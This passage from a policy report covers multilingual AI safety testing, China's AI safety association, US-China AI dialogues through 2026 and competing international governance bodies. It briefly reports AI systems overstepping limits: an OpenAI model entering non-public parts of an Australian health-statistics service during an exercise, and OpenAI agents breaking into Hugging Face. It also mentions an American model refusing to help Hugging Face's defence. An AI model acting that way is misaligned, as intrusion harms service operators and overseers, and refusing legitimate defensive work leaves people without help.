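Better translation would solve part of the problem. Vij and colleagues found that literal translations were inadequate because they kept foreign names and references that made the questions odd. This happened even with a benchmark from Asia, as the exercise took 48 questions from AnswerCarefully, a safety dataset by Japan's National Institute of Informatics. In Telugu, a question about the parentage of someone in Yokohama produced an incoherent biography of a film star.

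The automatic judges were often wrong, so fluent reviewers are also necessary, but fluency is not always enough. Canada's institute translated the Cantonese questions for readers in Hong Kong but judged the answers by the laws and customs of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One question was supposed to test whether a model would help someone infringe the copyright in T. S. Eliot's poetry, but that copyright had already expired in Canada.

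It is less clear whether the evaluators must also work in the country concerned. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) points out that the network tested agents in Telugu and Hindi although it had no member institute in India. Kenya's institute brought local concerns into the exercise by writing ten new tasks about fraud, including phishing and impersonation, but Singapore ran those tasks and supplied the scoring method. Adan and colleagues want participating institutes to have direct access to the models and to lead part of each exercise.

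Their strongest argument is that an institute that can run its own tests can repeat them when a developer updates a model, without waiting for another country to organise an exercise. They do not show that local control would have produced different findings, and they acknowledge that the records cannot prove it would have made the scoring more reliable.

Whether testing needs local people therefore depends on the harm. A recipe for a biological weapon is dangerous in any country, so a good translation and a fluent reviewer who knows the science may be enough to test for it. For ethnic stereotypes or a scam that imitates a local bank, people who know the society have to decide what to look for before anyone translates a question. Singapore's first challenge supports this, because its testers found biases that the usual American benchmark was not designed to detect.

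Local testing is expensive. IMDA found that reviewing answers was the hardest part of its first challenge, and it planned to turn the results into automated benchmarks. Developers could then check for known biases cheaply, but people would still have to find new ones and check the automatic scores. None of these exercises compared a local team with a central team that used translated questions and had the same model and budget. An institute could do this to learn how much local evaluators add, by counting the serious failures that only one of the teams found.

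## What the dialogues have changed in policy

Britain made the first big attempt to bring Beijing into official talks on catastrophic AI risk when it invited China to its summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Liz Truss, a former prime minister, asked her successor, Rishi Sunak, to withdraw the invitation because Beijing saw AI as a means of state control. Sunak answered that no serious strategy for AI could leave out one of the leading AI powers.

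China's vice-minister of science and technology attended the first day, and China signed the summit's declaration along with 27 other countries and the European Union. The declaration warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. On the second day, a smaller group of governments and companies that did not include China agreed on a separate statement about testing new models.

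The Bletchley Declaration committed its signatories to very little, and China did not sign the ministers' statement in Seoul six months later. Inviting China to Bletchley may have mattered more because its delegation saw Britain and the United States announce the first AI safety institutes. Several influential Chinese experts soon wanted China to have one too.

### How China got its safety association

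*How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) recounts the history of the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). The study, written for the Carnegie Endowment, draws on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese media reports and Party documents.

Four people stand out in their account. The computer scientist Andrew Yao helped found the IDAIS meetings. Xue Lan, a policy scholar at Tsinghua University, advises China's cabinet and signed two of the first three IDAIS statements. Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk and briefed the UN Security Council that year. Fu Ying, a former vice-minister of foreign affairs, runs a security studies centre at Tsinghua that has long held talks with American think tanks.

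These four were prominent in China before foreigners began inviting them to AI safety meetings. Yao, for example, had won the Turing Award in 2000. But Singer and colleagues argue that the international statements and the Bletchley summit made AI safety a more legitimate subject for Chinese policy. The meetings presumably also made the four the obvious people for a foreign government to contact, which would have been useful once Beijing wanted a counterpart to the new institutes.

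The idea of a Chinese AI safety institute became public in June 2024, at a conference of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. Several Chinese panellists welcomed it in response to comments by Max Tegmark, who later helped plan Singapore's meetings, during a panel on AI safety. The next month the Communist Party's leaders set the goal of "establishing an AI safety supervision and regulation system". They did not say which risks they meant, but they listed the goal alongside pandemics and cybersecurity, and some experts took this as encouragement.

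Groups in Beijing and Shanghai then rushed to set up institutions that might become the national one, and people put up websites claiming to represent a Chinese AI safety institute. In September, Zeng showed a slide at the United Nations that mentioned a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network". No official announcement came until February 2025, when CnAISDA appeared at a side event of the Paris AI summit.

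The association is a coalition of existing bodies, including Tsinghua, the Beijing Academy, Shanghai AI Lab and CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank. It mainly represents China in international discussions, and it also advises the government. In mid-2025 it seemed to have no staff, research teams or budget of its own, and its listed address and telephone number were Tsinghua's. By comparison, Britain's institute started with £50 million a year and more than 100 staff.

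CnAISDA does not test models, and the study suggests several reasons. Some of its members already test them, so a central laboratory might duplicate their work. Giving one member the job would have meant favoring it over its rivals, which the government could avoid by forming a coalition. A national tester with real authority could also have slowed Chinese companies just after DeepSeek's success, when Beijing wanted AI to help revive the economy. These are inferences from the association's design, since no official has publicly explained the choice.

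### Concern about AI or a seat abroad?

A sceptic could say that Beijing created CnAISDA because other powers had safety institutes and China wanted to join their discussions. Considerable evidence supports this view. The association debuted in Paris, and its website appeared to exist only in English. Its English name puts "safety" before "development", while its Chinese name reverses the order.

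The document that CnAISDA presented in Paris has a similar discrepancy. The English text calls for "early warning thresholds" for AI systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks. IDAIS, which Yao helped found, had used almost the same term in Venice five months earlier, so the idea seems to have passed from a scientists' meeting into a semi-official document. But the Chinese text calls only for early warnings, without mentioning thresholds, so a translator may have just chosen a familiar phrase. The Chinese text does keep the reference to catastrophic and existential risks, which suggests that it wasn't included only to impress foreigners.

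Singer and colleagues accept much of the sceptical explanation. They think the founders sincerely worry about catastrophe but the government backed them mostly because it wanted to take part in global discussions. Their interviews probably can't establish how much each motive counted. People who spent years promoting AI safety in China have reason to think their efforts worked, and the officials who approved the association may have had reasons they did not disclose. Oliver Guest, who co-wrote the study, also co-wrote a guide to organising AI safety dialogues.

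If Beijing wanted CnAISDA only to represent China abroad, it could leave the body without staff indefinitely, but if the founders have gained influence at home, Chinese rules should change. In April 2025 the Politburo, the Party's top decision-making group, held a study session on AI, and the official summary called for "systems for technical monitoring, risk warning, and emergency response". Singer and colleagues see this as a sign that the founders may be influencing the leadership. They named that July's World AI Conference in Shanghai as an early test, but the plan that China published there dealt mostly with development. Later versions of the AI Safety Governance Framework took loss of control more seriously, though nobody has shown that CnAISDA was responsible.

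The companies' safety commitments are a better example of China adopting a foreign idea. CAICT, a member of CnAISDA, helped to run a Chinese version of the commitments that companies had made in Seoul. It signed up 17 companies, whereas only one Chinese company had signed the original. Singer and colleagues think that ideas spread more easily this way, when a country adopts them for its own reasons, than through a treaty. So far, though, Chinese companies have changed what they promise more than what they publish.

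### From Brookings and Tsinghua to Geneva

Fu Ying's centre at Tsinghua began a series of unofficial talks with the Brookings Institution in October 2019. She led them with John Allen, a retired Marine general who was then president of Brookings. The participants talked about AI in national security, a subject the IDAIS scientists have mostly avoided. Fu and Allen wrote in 2020 that they had discussed which targets should be off limits to AI-enabled weapons.

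The talks had good connections on the American side too. In April 2024 Ryan Hass, who had handled China policy in the Obama White House, and Colin Kahl, the Pentagon's policy chief until 2023, published a Brookings essay on how to prepare an official dialogue. American and Chinese officials met in Geneva a month later. The essay did not cause the meeting, which the two presidents had agreed to in November 2023, but people like Hass and Kahl can carry proposals into government without anyone recording it.

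The US and Chinese governments held their first meeting devoted to AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. It produced no joint statement or shared project. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* attributes this partly to who attended. The National Security Council and the State Department led the American team, which included specialists in AI safety and sensitive technologies. The foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led China's team, with support from the science ministry, the internet regulator and others.

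The Americans came to the meeting to discuss particular dangers, including China's misuse of AI. The Chinese diplomats seem to have treated it more like earlier talks on climate change, as a way to steady the whole relationship, and they objected to American limits on chips. Diplomats with that goal have little to say about how to test a model, and AI specialists have no authority to discuss export controls. China also wanted the United Nations to have the central role in making rules for AI, which the United States did not endorse.

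Both governments still described the talks as constructive. In November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi met in Lima, the White House announced that they had affirmed the need for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. According to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, an issue of Concordia's newsletter, the Geneva meeting produced this agreement.

Crediting the Geneva talks with the two presidents' statement on human control of nuclear weapons may be too generous. The United States, Britain and France had already promised in 2022 to keep people in control of their nuclear weapons, and there was no sign that China planned to do otherwise, so neither president gave up anything by agreeing. The unofficial talks had covered related topics for five years and may have made the subject familiar to Chinese officials, but the statement was also an easy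 success for two leaders at their last meeting.

### Two years without talks

The two governments then stopped discussing AI risks formally. Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025 and within hours revoked Biden's main order on AI. His vice-president, JD Vance, told the Paris summit that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. CnAISDA, whose most important potential partner was the United States, made its debut at the same summit. The founding director of America's safety institute resigned, and the government later renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

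American sanctions made contact even harder. The Commerce Department put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a member of CnAISDA, on its list of restricted organisations. Singapore had worked with the academy on red-teaming, but the listing gave American officials a reason to avoid it.

Unofficial contact continued throughout. IDAIS met in Shanghai in July 2025. At the start of 2026, Zhao Hai, a scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, called for official talks to resume at the World Economic Forum in Davos. In February, Fu urged cooperation on catastrophic risks at the Munich Security Conference.

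### The official talks of 2026

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, and he and Xi agreed to start a government dialogue on AI. China's foreign ministry announced the agreement on 19 May without saying what the dialogue would cover. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said its purpose was to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors", such as terrorists and criminals. Trump was less certain, telling Fox News that he wanted some guardrails but that it was hard to agree on them "when we are competing with each other".

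Bessent expected talks to begin within four to eight weeks, but they began only after about four months. In September, Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York for the eighth round of trade talks, and Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the two countries discussed AI there for the first time under their trade arrangement. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) adds that the American team proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that affect national security.

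Xi arrived in Washington the same week. On the morning of their summit, Trump posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the Department of Justice). Yet by the end of the visit the two governments had agreed on a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents, with the next round due in November, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). They could not agree on a name for the dialogue, which China calls the AI Dialogue and the White House calls the Super Intelligence Dialogue, after the Trump administration's preferred term for advanced AI.

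| Meeting | What the governments announced | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | Constructive talks and interest in more | A joint statement or shared project |
| Lima, November 2024 | Human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons | Any way to check |
| Beijing, May 2026 | A new government dialogue on AI | An agreed agenda |
| New York and Washington, September 2026 | A first session within the trade talks, a regular dialogue, an incident channel | Staff for the channel, rules on when to use it |
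| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Human involvement in military decisions (American account) | A written text |

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports two versions of what they agreed. Bessent first said that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, and then that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. The second version is much weaker, because an army could comply with it while letting drones choose their own targets once a battle had started. Voice of America found no mention of the agreement in any written statement from the talks. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither government has explained how the promise will work.

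Xiao Qian, who works at Fu's centre, had asked both governments to avoid new technology restrictions just before a meeting. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened its limits on chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres, but Xi still met Trump. This suggests that Beijing did not make talks conditional on chips, at least between leaders, though the new limits may have made it less forthcoming.

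### Have the officials got down to work?

The September session in New York is the only working-level discussion of AI that the two governments have clearly confirmed since Geneva. It was part of a trade negotiation, and neither government has said how long it lasted or whether anyone who tests AI models took part.

It is unclear whether the November round took place. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent expected the dialogue in Shenzhen to include an exchange of testing methods. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* reported on 17 November that the governments had announced no separate date for the dialogue, and China's summary of the September agreement did not mention testing. By early December there seemed to be no public report that technical officials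 had met. They may have met privately, or the governments may have counted the presidents' conversation as the November round. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

Bessent and He, who handle trade, now lead the talks. They are more powerful than the diplomats who went to Geneva, and they meet often. But they also negotiate tariffs, so either could easily use an AI agreement as a bargaining chip, which most of the Americans who favour dialogue want to prevent. The main public accounts of the 2026 talks do not mention CnAISDA, although its founders built it to deal with foreign governments.

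### What brought the governments back

Organisers of unofficial dialogues could claim the talks of 2026 as a success, since many of the ideas were theirs first. Xiao called for "communication mechanisms for AI-related incidents" on 12 May, just before the Beijing summit, and the United States proposed such a mechanism four months later.

However, many other people had the same idea. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, and any official worried about a dangerous misunderstanding might think of one. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI both asked the Security Council for incident reporting in the week of Xi's visit. Similar wording is also weak evidence of the dialogues' influence. Roytburg points out that Xi's remark in Washington about keeping AI "always under human control" closely resembled speeches at the Security Council the day before. But a Chinese government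 committee that Xue chaired had used the same phrase in 2021, two years before Bletchley.

Timing is also a problem for this explanation. The unofficial talks continued from 2019 onwards, while official talks began, stopped for two years and began again, so something else must have determined when the governments were willing to meet.

Anthropic's Mythos model may be one reason the United States and China planned to talk. In April 2026 Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations because it was so good at hacking. Epoch AI, a research group, later confirmed a jump in its ability to exploit software flaws, but was less sure how much better it was at finding them. Bessent mentioned Mythos in May while explaining why the two countries would talk, and his aim of keeping powerful models from non-state actors fits a model with its hacking ability. An essay by a leading Chinese foreign policy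 institute, published during the Beijing summit, also cited Mythos as a sign of how fast the risks were growing.

Anthropic's announcement of its Mythos model explains Washington's change of mind better than Beijing's. Trump's administration had shown little interest in dialogue until that spring, but China had wanted some kind of dialogue since 2023, and Zhao and Fu were asking for cooperation before the announcement.

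The other possible explanation is ordinary diplomacy. Nearly every official step came at or just before a meeting of the two presidents, who like to have an agreement to announce, and a dialogue on AI is easier to agree to than a cut in tariffs. Trump had also accepted an invitation to Beijing months before Mythos appeared, so the summit would have taken place anyway.

Trump and Xi met in South Korea in October 2025, during a trade truce, but no AI dialogue resulted, so a presidential meeting was not enough by itself. They agreed to a dialogue seven months later. The most obvious change in between was Mythos, though Chinese models had also improved and the trade talks had become more regular.

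Most likely, the summits created the opportunity and Mythos gave the Americans a reason to use it. Years of unofficial contact may then have supplied some of the content, as well as people on both sides who already knew the arguments. On this account, outreach played a smaller role than its organisers might hope, but not a trivial one, since officials who are suddenly frightened tend to turn to whatever proposals are ready.

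Several kinds of evidence could show whether this is right:

- **Summit planning papers.** If AI safety was on the American agenda for Beijing before April 2026, Mythos mattered less than it seems.
- **Drafts of the incident channel.** A feature that first appeared in the Brookings–Tsinghua talks, and that officials would not have thought of on their own, would be much better evidence of influence than the general idea of a hotline.
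- **Interviews with officials who never attended unofficial meetings.** They have less reason to exaggerate the meetings' importance, and could say who first brought them each proposal.
- **The next diplomatic crisis.** If the presidents stop meeting and the technical officials carry on, the dialogue has support that does not depend on summits.

So far the clearest effects of outreach on policy are a new organisation, CnAISDA, some shared vocabulary and a group of well-placed Chinese experts who take catastrophic risks seriously. No dialogue is known to have led either government to stop or delay a model. A sign of further influence would be CnAISDA acquiring a budget, a staff or the power to delay the release of a Chinese model.

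### Proposals for making the talks useful

The most urgent proposals concern the incident channel, because the governments have already agreed to it. According to EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argues in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the two countries have no shared criteria for when an incident deserves a warning, and no shared understanding of how to respond to one.

A recent incident shows how hard the criteria may be to write. OpenAI said that during an internal exercise in June 2026 one of its models had entered non-public parts of an Australian service for health insurance statistics. The company found no evidence that the model had seen anyone's personal records. If the service had been Chinese, Washington would have had to decide whether an intrusion with no obvious damage was worth reporting. A low threshold would produce many embarrassing reports and perhaps reveal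 weaknesses in American models, but if the threshold were high, Beijing might discover the intrusion by itself and have to guess at its purpose.

Xiao has suggested that the governments rehearse such cases, either by running exercises together or by working through the same imaginary incident separately and comparing notes. An exercise needs no access to anyone's models, so it would avoid most of the worries about leaking technical knowledge. She also wants the governments to agree on what basic terms mean, which would help with a word as broad as *anquan*.

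Sun Chenghao, a colleague of Xiao's, suggests building on the Lima statement. Britain, France and Russia could join it, and China and the United States could work out in more detail what human control requires. Sun considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic, so the two countries would need to decide which uses are acceptable. Sorting satellite images is very different from recommending a launch, but a general with five minutes to decide might depend on an AI system that does either. Agreeing on acceptable uses would also give the promise made in Shenzhen some of the detail it lacks.

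Kyle Chan of Brookings thinks cooperation could start with small exchanges of non-sensitive technical information. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) reports that Brookings held a discussion about practical steps in October. Brookings, which began talking to Tsinghua in 2019, is thus still trying to influence the official agenda.

Amodei proposed a more ambitious sequence to the Security Council. Countries would first agree on rules that nobody opposes, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. They would then develop ways to check that countries keep their promises, and finally build a global alert system. Washington and Beijing have started with the alerts, the step that needs the least trust, but neither government has yet said publicly who will respond to them.

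## Who should take part in international AI governance

The official talks between Washington and Beijing leave out every other country. People who want international rules on AI disagree about whether this is a weakness. Some want the two leading powers to settle the hardest questions, while others prefer a group of allies, a network of technical experts or a body that any state can join. All four designs already exist in some form, and Asian countries take part in very different combinations of them.

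### An agreement between two powers

An agreement between the United States and China would cover most of the world's computing power for AI. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) cites a UN panel's estimate that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%. If the two presidents agreed on a limit, they could apply it to about 90% of that capacity without persuading anyone else.

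Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, found that Chinese developers still train their most advanced models largely on foreign chips, which they access through offshore partners. Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, has allegedly used Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. An agreement that covered only data centres in the United States and China would miss this training, so the two governments would need help from the countries that host it.

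Checking on each other would be harder still. At a session in Shanghai that Graylin and colleagues describe, speakers suggested how the two countries could cooperate without trusting each other. Each would keep its own laws, but they would agree on common terms for AI incidents, a format for reporting them and thresholds for deciding which were urgent. The precedent was the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, in which the American and Soviet navies settled on rules for avoiding dangerous encounters while remaining enemies. This approach would help with accidents that both countries can see, but it would not reveal a company secretly training a dangerous model.

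Other countries would have had no part in writing the rules. That hardly matters for a hotline, but it would matter for a limit on training, because South Korea and France have their own developers and might suspect the leading countries of protecting their position.

### Clubs

The Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) consists mostly of like-minded states. India, Japan, South Korea and Singapore were among its 15 founding members in 2020, according to the OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance*. GPAI partnered with the OECD in 2024, and a new country can now join only if all members agree, so any one government can keep China out.

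Members of such a club can agree on definitions and reporting forms fairly quickly. But selective membership has not made GPAI strict, since its work rests on the OECD's voluntary AI principles. Clubs can also lose interest in their own projects. The OECD relaunched the reporting system for Japan's Hiroshima process weeks before the G7's leaders met at Évian, France, in June 2026, but the leaders' texts did not mention it. The leaders had lunch with executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other companies. India and South Korea attended the summit as partner countries, but most Asian governments had less access to the leaders than the companies did.

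Pax Silica, which the US State Department launched in December 2025, is a club with more leverage. It aims to secure supply chains for semiconductors, AI and rare earths. Japan, South Korea and Singapore signed its first declaration. Ten more partners, including the European Union, Germany, the Netherlands and Kazakhstan, joined at a summit in Washington in June 2026, bringing the total to 24. Taiwan endorsed the principles in a separate statement.

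The declaration is not binding, but the members make most of the machines that produce advanced chips. Together with Taiwan, whose factories make most of those chips, they could refuse to supply a developer that ignored a safety rule. So far the members have used the group for trade. The State Department's first call for funding proposals is for a platform that records where chips and minerals come from and speeds them through customs, beginning with a pilot in Panama. A government that wanted to limit large training runs would also need to know where chips go, so the same records might one day be used for a safety agreement.

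Tanner and colleagues also summarise an expert discussion in July, where several participants wondered what Pax Silica had to offer when it had no public plan. Many signatories wanted reassurance that they would keep access to American frontier models, because the US government had delayed the release of Anthropic's Fable 5. They may therefore have joined for much the same reason that poorer countries accept Chinese offers of technology.

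A club without China can do little about Chinese models. Even if its members agreed to delay the release of dangerous open-weight models, a Chinese company could still publish one. Members would also have less contact with developers whose products they use. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face used a Chinese model, GLM-5.2, in its defence because an American model had refused to help. Admitting China would solve these problems but would defeat much of the purpose of Pax Silica, which the United States set up largely to reduce its dependence on Chinese suppliers.

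The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened a binding treaty on AI, human rights and democracy for signature in September 2024. Any country that accepts its terms can join. Engadget's *The US, UK, EU and other major nations* reported that many major Asian countries were absent at the start. Japan signed the following February. The treaty needs five ratifications to take effect. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, wrote in August that fewer than half of the eligible states had signed it and none had ratified it.

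### Networks of scientists and testers

The international network of AI safety institutes had ten founding members in November 2024, three of them Asian: Japan, South Korea and Singapore. China and India are not members. The institutes decide together what to test and how to score the answers, so the network can establish fairly narrow facts, such as how often a model gives dangerous advice in Korean. It cannot order a developer to hand over a model or delay a release.

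India's absence has already affected the network's work, because the network tested agents in Hindi and Telugu without an Indian institute. China's absence matters more for any future agreement. If Washington and Beijing promise not to release models above some level of danger, they will need a test whose results both accept. Cai Cuihong has said that China would not treat American results as an international standard. The two sides would have less to dispute if their engineers had designed the test together.

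It isn't clear whom the network should invite from China. The China AI Safety and Development Association represents the country abroad but does not test models. Triolo, a contributor to *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, considers Shanghai AI Lab perhaps the most technically capable evaluator in China. Its OpenCompass system runs hundreds of tests on language models and on models that also handle images. But the lab also builds its own models, and there is little public evidence that it can demand access to Alibaba's or DeepSeek's models before release. American institutes have a similar problem, because they depend on developers agreeing to give them access.

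Members would probably share less about dangerous AI abilities if a Chinese institute joined. They could keep the most sensitive work, such as how to get a model to explain a pathogen, within a smaller group and open the rest. If they exclude China, it may build its own network. At a summit in Geneva in July 2026, CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, invited organisations around the world to pool their tests and skills.

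Including China has been easier for the International AI Safety Report, because governments contribute advice to it and don't have to make commitments. The governments at the Bletchley summit commissioned the report, and Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) produced the second edition. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated expert advisers. The nominators include China, India, Indonesia, Japan, the Philippines, Singapore and South Korea, but not the United States.

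The advisers comment on drafts, and then the independent writing team decides what to print. Governments therefore have less control than they do over the UN's climate reports, whose summaries they approve line by line, and no ministry can remove a finding that embarrasses it. In return, the report recommends no policies, so a government can take part without accepting any limit on its companies.

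Its writers are a much narrower group than its advisers. Only one of the more than 30 writers, Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, is listed with an organisation based in Asia. Its senior advisers included Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University. The South Korean companies Naver and LG reviewed drafts, but no Chinese company did.

The report's scope has also narrowed. The 2025 edition covered bias, privacy, copyright and the environment, while the 2026 edition concentrates on risks from the most capable models and leaves those subjects to others, including a new UN panel. In a one-page foreword to the report, which is mostly about other subjects, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, wrote that for India and the Global South, safety is closely tied to inclusion. He asked for fair access to computing power and data.

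### The UN's panel and dialogue

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, drawn from all five UN regions. Its co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. The panel's first report, published in July 2026, covers subjects from child safety to the economy, a wider range than Bengio's other report, but both reports raise concerns about controlling AI. The panel estimates that the length of software tasks AI agents can complete is doubling every four to seven months, while reliable methods of controlling the agents lag behind.

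The panel also refused to recommend policies because its co-chairs thought recommendations would politicise the evidence. Its members are more diverse than the other report's writers, but Bengio leads both. He also helped found the IDAIS meetings and worked on the Singapore Consensus, so when these bodies agree about a danger, their agreement does not amount to four independent opinions.

Governments discussed the panel's findings at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. All 193 UN members could attend, along with companies, academics and campaigners. Some participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise saw the dialogue as the first real chance for governments in the Global South to influence AI governance. Others found it abstract. The dialogue has no power to make rules or inspect anyone, and its mandate provides for only one more session,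 in New York in May 2027.

The organisers spent six months consulting governments and others, who sent more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. The governments' ranking fits what China, India and many Southeast Asian officials have asked for. A body in which only governments vote would therefore probably choose different priorities from one that included researchers and civil society.

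The ranking is easy to overinterpret. A government that puts training and computing power first may still care a great deal about safety, and it needs trained people to enforce any safety rule. The respondents also chose to take part, and groups with paid policy staff can more easily write a submission. Without a breakdown by country, nobody can tell whether Asian researchers disagree with their governments or whether Western organisations wrote most of the submissions that put safety first.

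The two leading powers disagree about the UN's role in governing AI. China wants that role to be central. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, told the Security Council that the United States would "totally reject" efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control of AI, as AI Safety in China reported. The United States did send an adviser to Geneva, who spoke about economic growth and AI adoption.

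On 23 November 2026 the UN's secretary-general, António Guterres, called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*. Such oversight would go well beyond anything the dialogue can do now. But Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to pursue the framework, and only one session of the dialogue is due before the deadline. A framework could pass without American support, but it would not bind the United States, which has three-quarters of the computing power.

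### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

China has meanwhile founded its own organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, and representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai a year later. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes it as an independent intergovernmental body that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. Guterres attended the ceremony.

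More countries soon signed. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) names Brunei, Iran, Sudan, Togo and Vietnam among those that did so on 31 July. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) lists 37 members, and by November the foreign ministry counted 38, according to the Chinese business news service Yicai. The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* counted ten African countries among the original 29, and SESEC's longer list includes 13, although some experts in the July discussion said that few African countries had taken part.

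Seven of ASEAN's 11 members have signed, including Indonesia, Malaysia and Vietnam. Singapore, Thailand and the Philippines have not, although Chua and colleagues considered these three the countries best able to do safety research for the region. Japan, South Korea and India have not signed either. The table shows how little WAICO overlaps with the older bodies in Asia.

| Country | Founded the institutes' network | Founded GPAI | Nominated an adviser to the 2026 International AI Safety Report | Signed the WAICO agreement |
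|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| India | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Indonesia | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Japan | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Philippines | No | No | Yes | No |
| Singapore | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| South Korea | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Vietnam | No | No | Not listed | Yes |

Some countries elsewhere have been less cautious about joining groups on both sides. Kenya belongs to the network of AI safety institutes and signed the WAICO agreement, and Kazakhstan signed both the WAICO agreement and the Pax Silica declaration within a month. Governments that want chips from one power and training from the other have good reason to do the same.

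The agreement is mostly about development. Magliveras, who reviewed it article by article, lists WAICO's purposes as making AI available to all, expanding cooperation, closing the gap in access between countries, and addressing risks together. Its functions include matching countries that need technology with those that can supply it, building skills, and aligning governance rules and technical standards. WAICO is limited to civilian AI, so it will not cover autonomous weapons or AI in nuclear command.

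A Council of all the members makes decisions, and a Secretariat carries them out. At least two-thirds of the members must be present for the Council to decide anything. Members try to reach consensus, but if that fails, a two-thirds majority of those voting can decide. With 38 full members, the quorum would be 26 and 18 votes could carry a decision, so fewer than half the members could set policy for all of them. China has no formal veto under these rules, though its money and technology will give it a great deal of influence.

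Members will pay annual contributions on a scale borrowed from the Universal Postal Union, which sorts countries into classes. The Council can also accept money from companies and individuals if this doesn't distort WAICO's aims. A Chinese AI company could presumably pay for a training programme that used its own models. SESEC sees a resemblance to the Belt and Road programme and leaves open whether members will adopt Chinese standards.

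The agreement takes effect after only three ratifications. China's legislature approved it on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026), and the foreign ministry said China was the first to ratify. Magliveras warns that if few others follow, a supposedly global organisation could begin as little more than an arrangement between two countries.

WAICO has no inspectors, though the Council could create a subsidiary body to test models. Magliveras thinks the organisation might eventually write binding rules, which the UN would find hard to ignore. But China is the only member with companies near the frontier, so a strict rule on advanced models would mainly restrict Chinese companies. Beijing is unlikely to seek such a rule while its American rivals remain outside WAICO.

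Graylin says WAICO may be a rival to the UN, designed to set standards before the UN can agree on any, or a supplement that provides the training and computing power that Guterres also wants to fund. He thinks China intends it as a rival but expects it to work as a supplement in practice. He recommends that other countries send observers, which the agreement allows, and help write any standards for testing. This would be an easy way for Japan or Singapore to find out which explanation is right, but their officials would lend some prestige to an organisation that hasn't done anything yet.

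### Could any of these bodies slow frontier AI?

Calls to slow the most advanced AI would test all of these designs. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. In September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for a slowdown, and in November he gave details in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wanted evaluators inside the leading companies, government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company used a much stronger model to help build the next one, but not a general pause.

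American companies would be reluctant to wait unless Chinese companies did the same. In May, McGuire estimated the American lead at eight months, so a 90-day wait could shrink it by up to three months if China carried on as before. The wait would also be very hard for outsiders to check, because it would start when a company finished a model and end when its engineers began using that model for research, both of which happen inside the company. An inspector might have to examine internal records of which model wrote which code. Cai's conditions would rule out such an audit, and Amodei's competitors might object just as strongly to Chinese inspectors.

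Evaluators from each country could work at home and exchange their conclusions, but each government would then have to trust the other's evaluators. Kim Myuhng-joo's idea of South Korea as a third-party evaluator is meant to solve this problem, though South Korea is about to start its own frontier programme. It could use the time to catch up if the rules applied only to the leaders, but might have to slow a programme that had barely begun if they applied to everyone.

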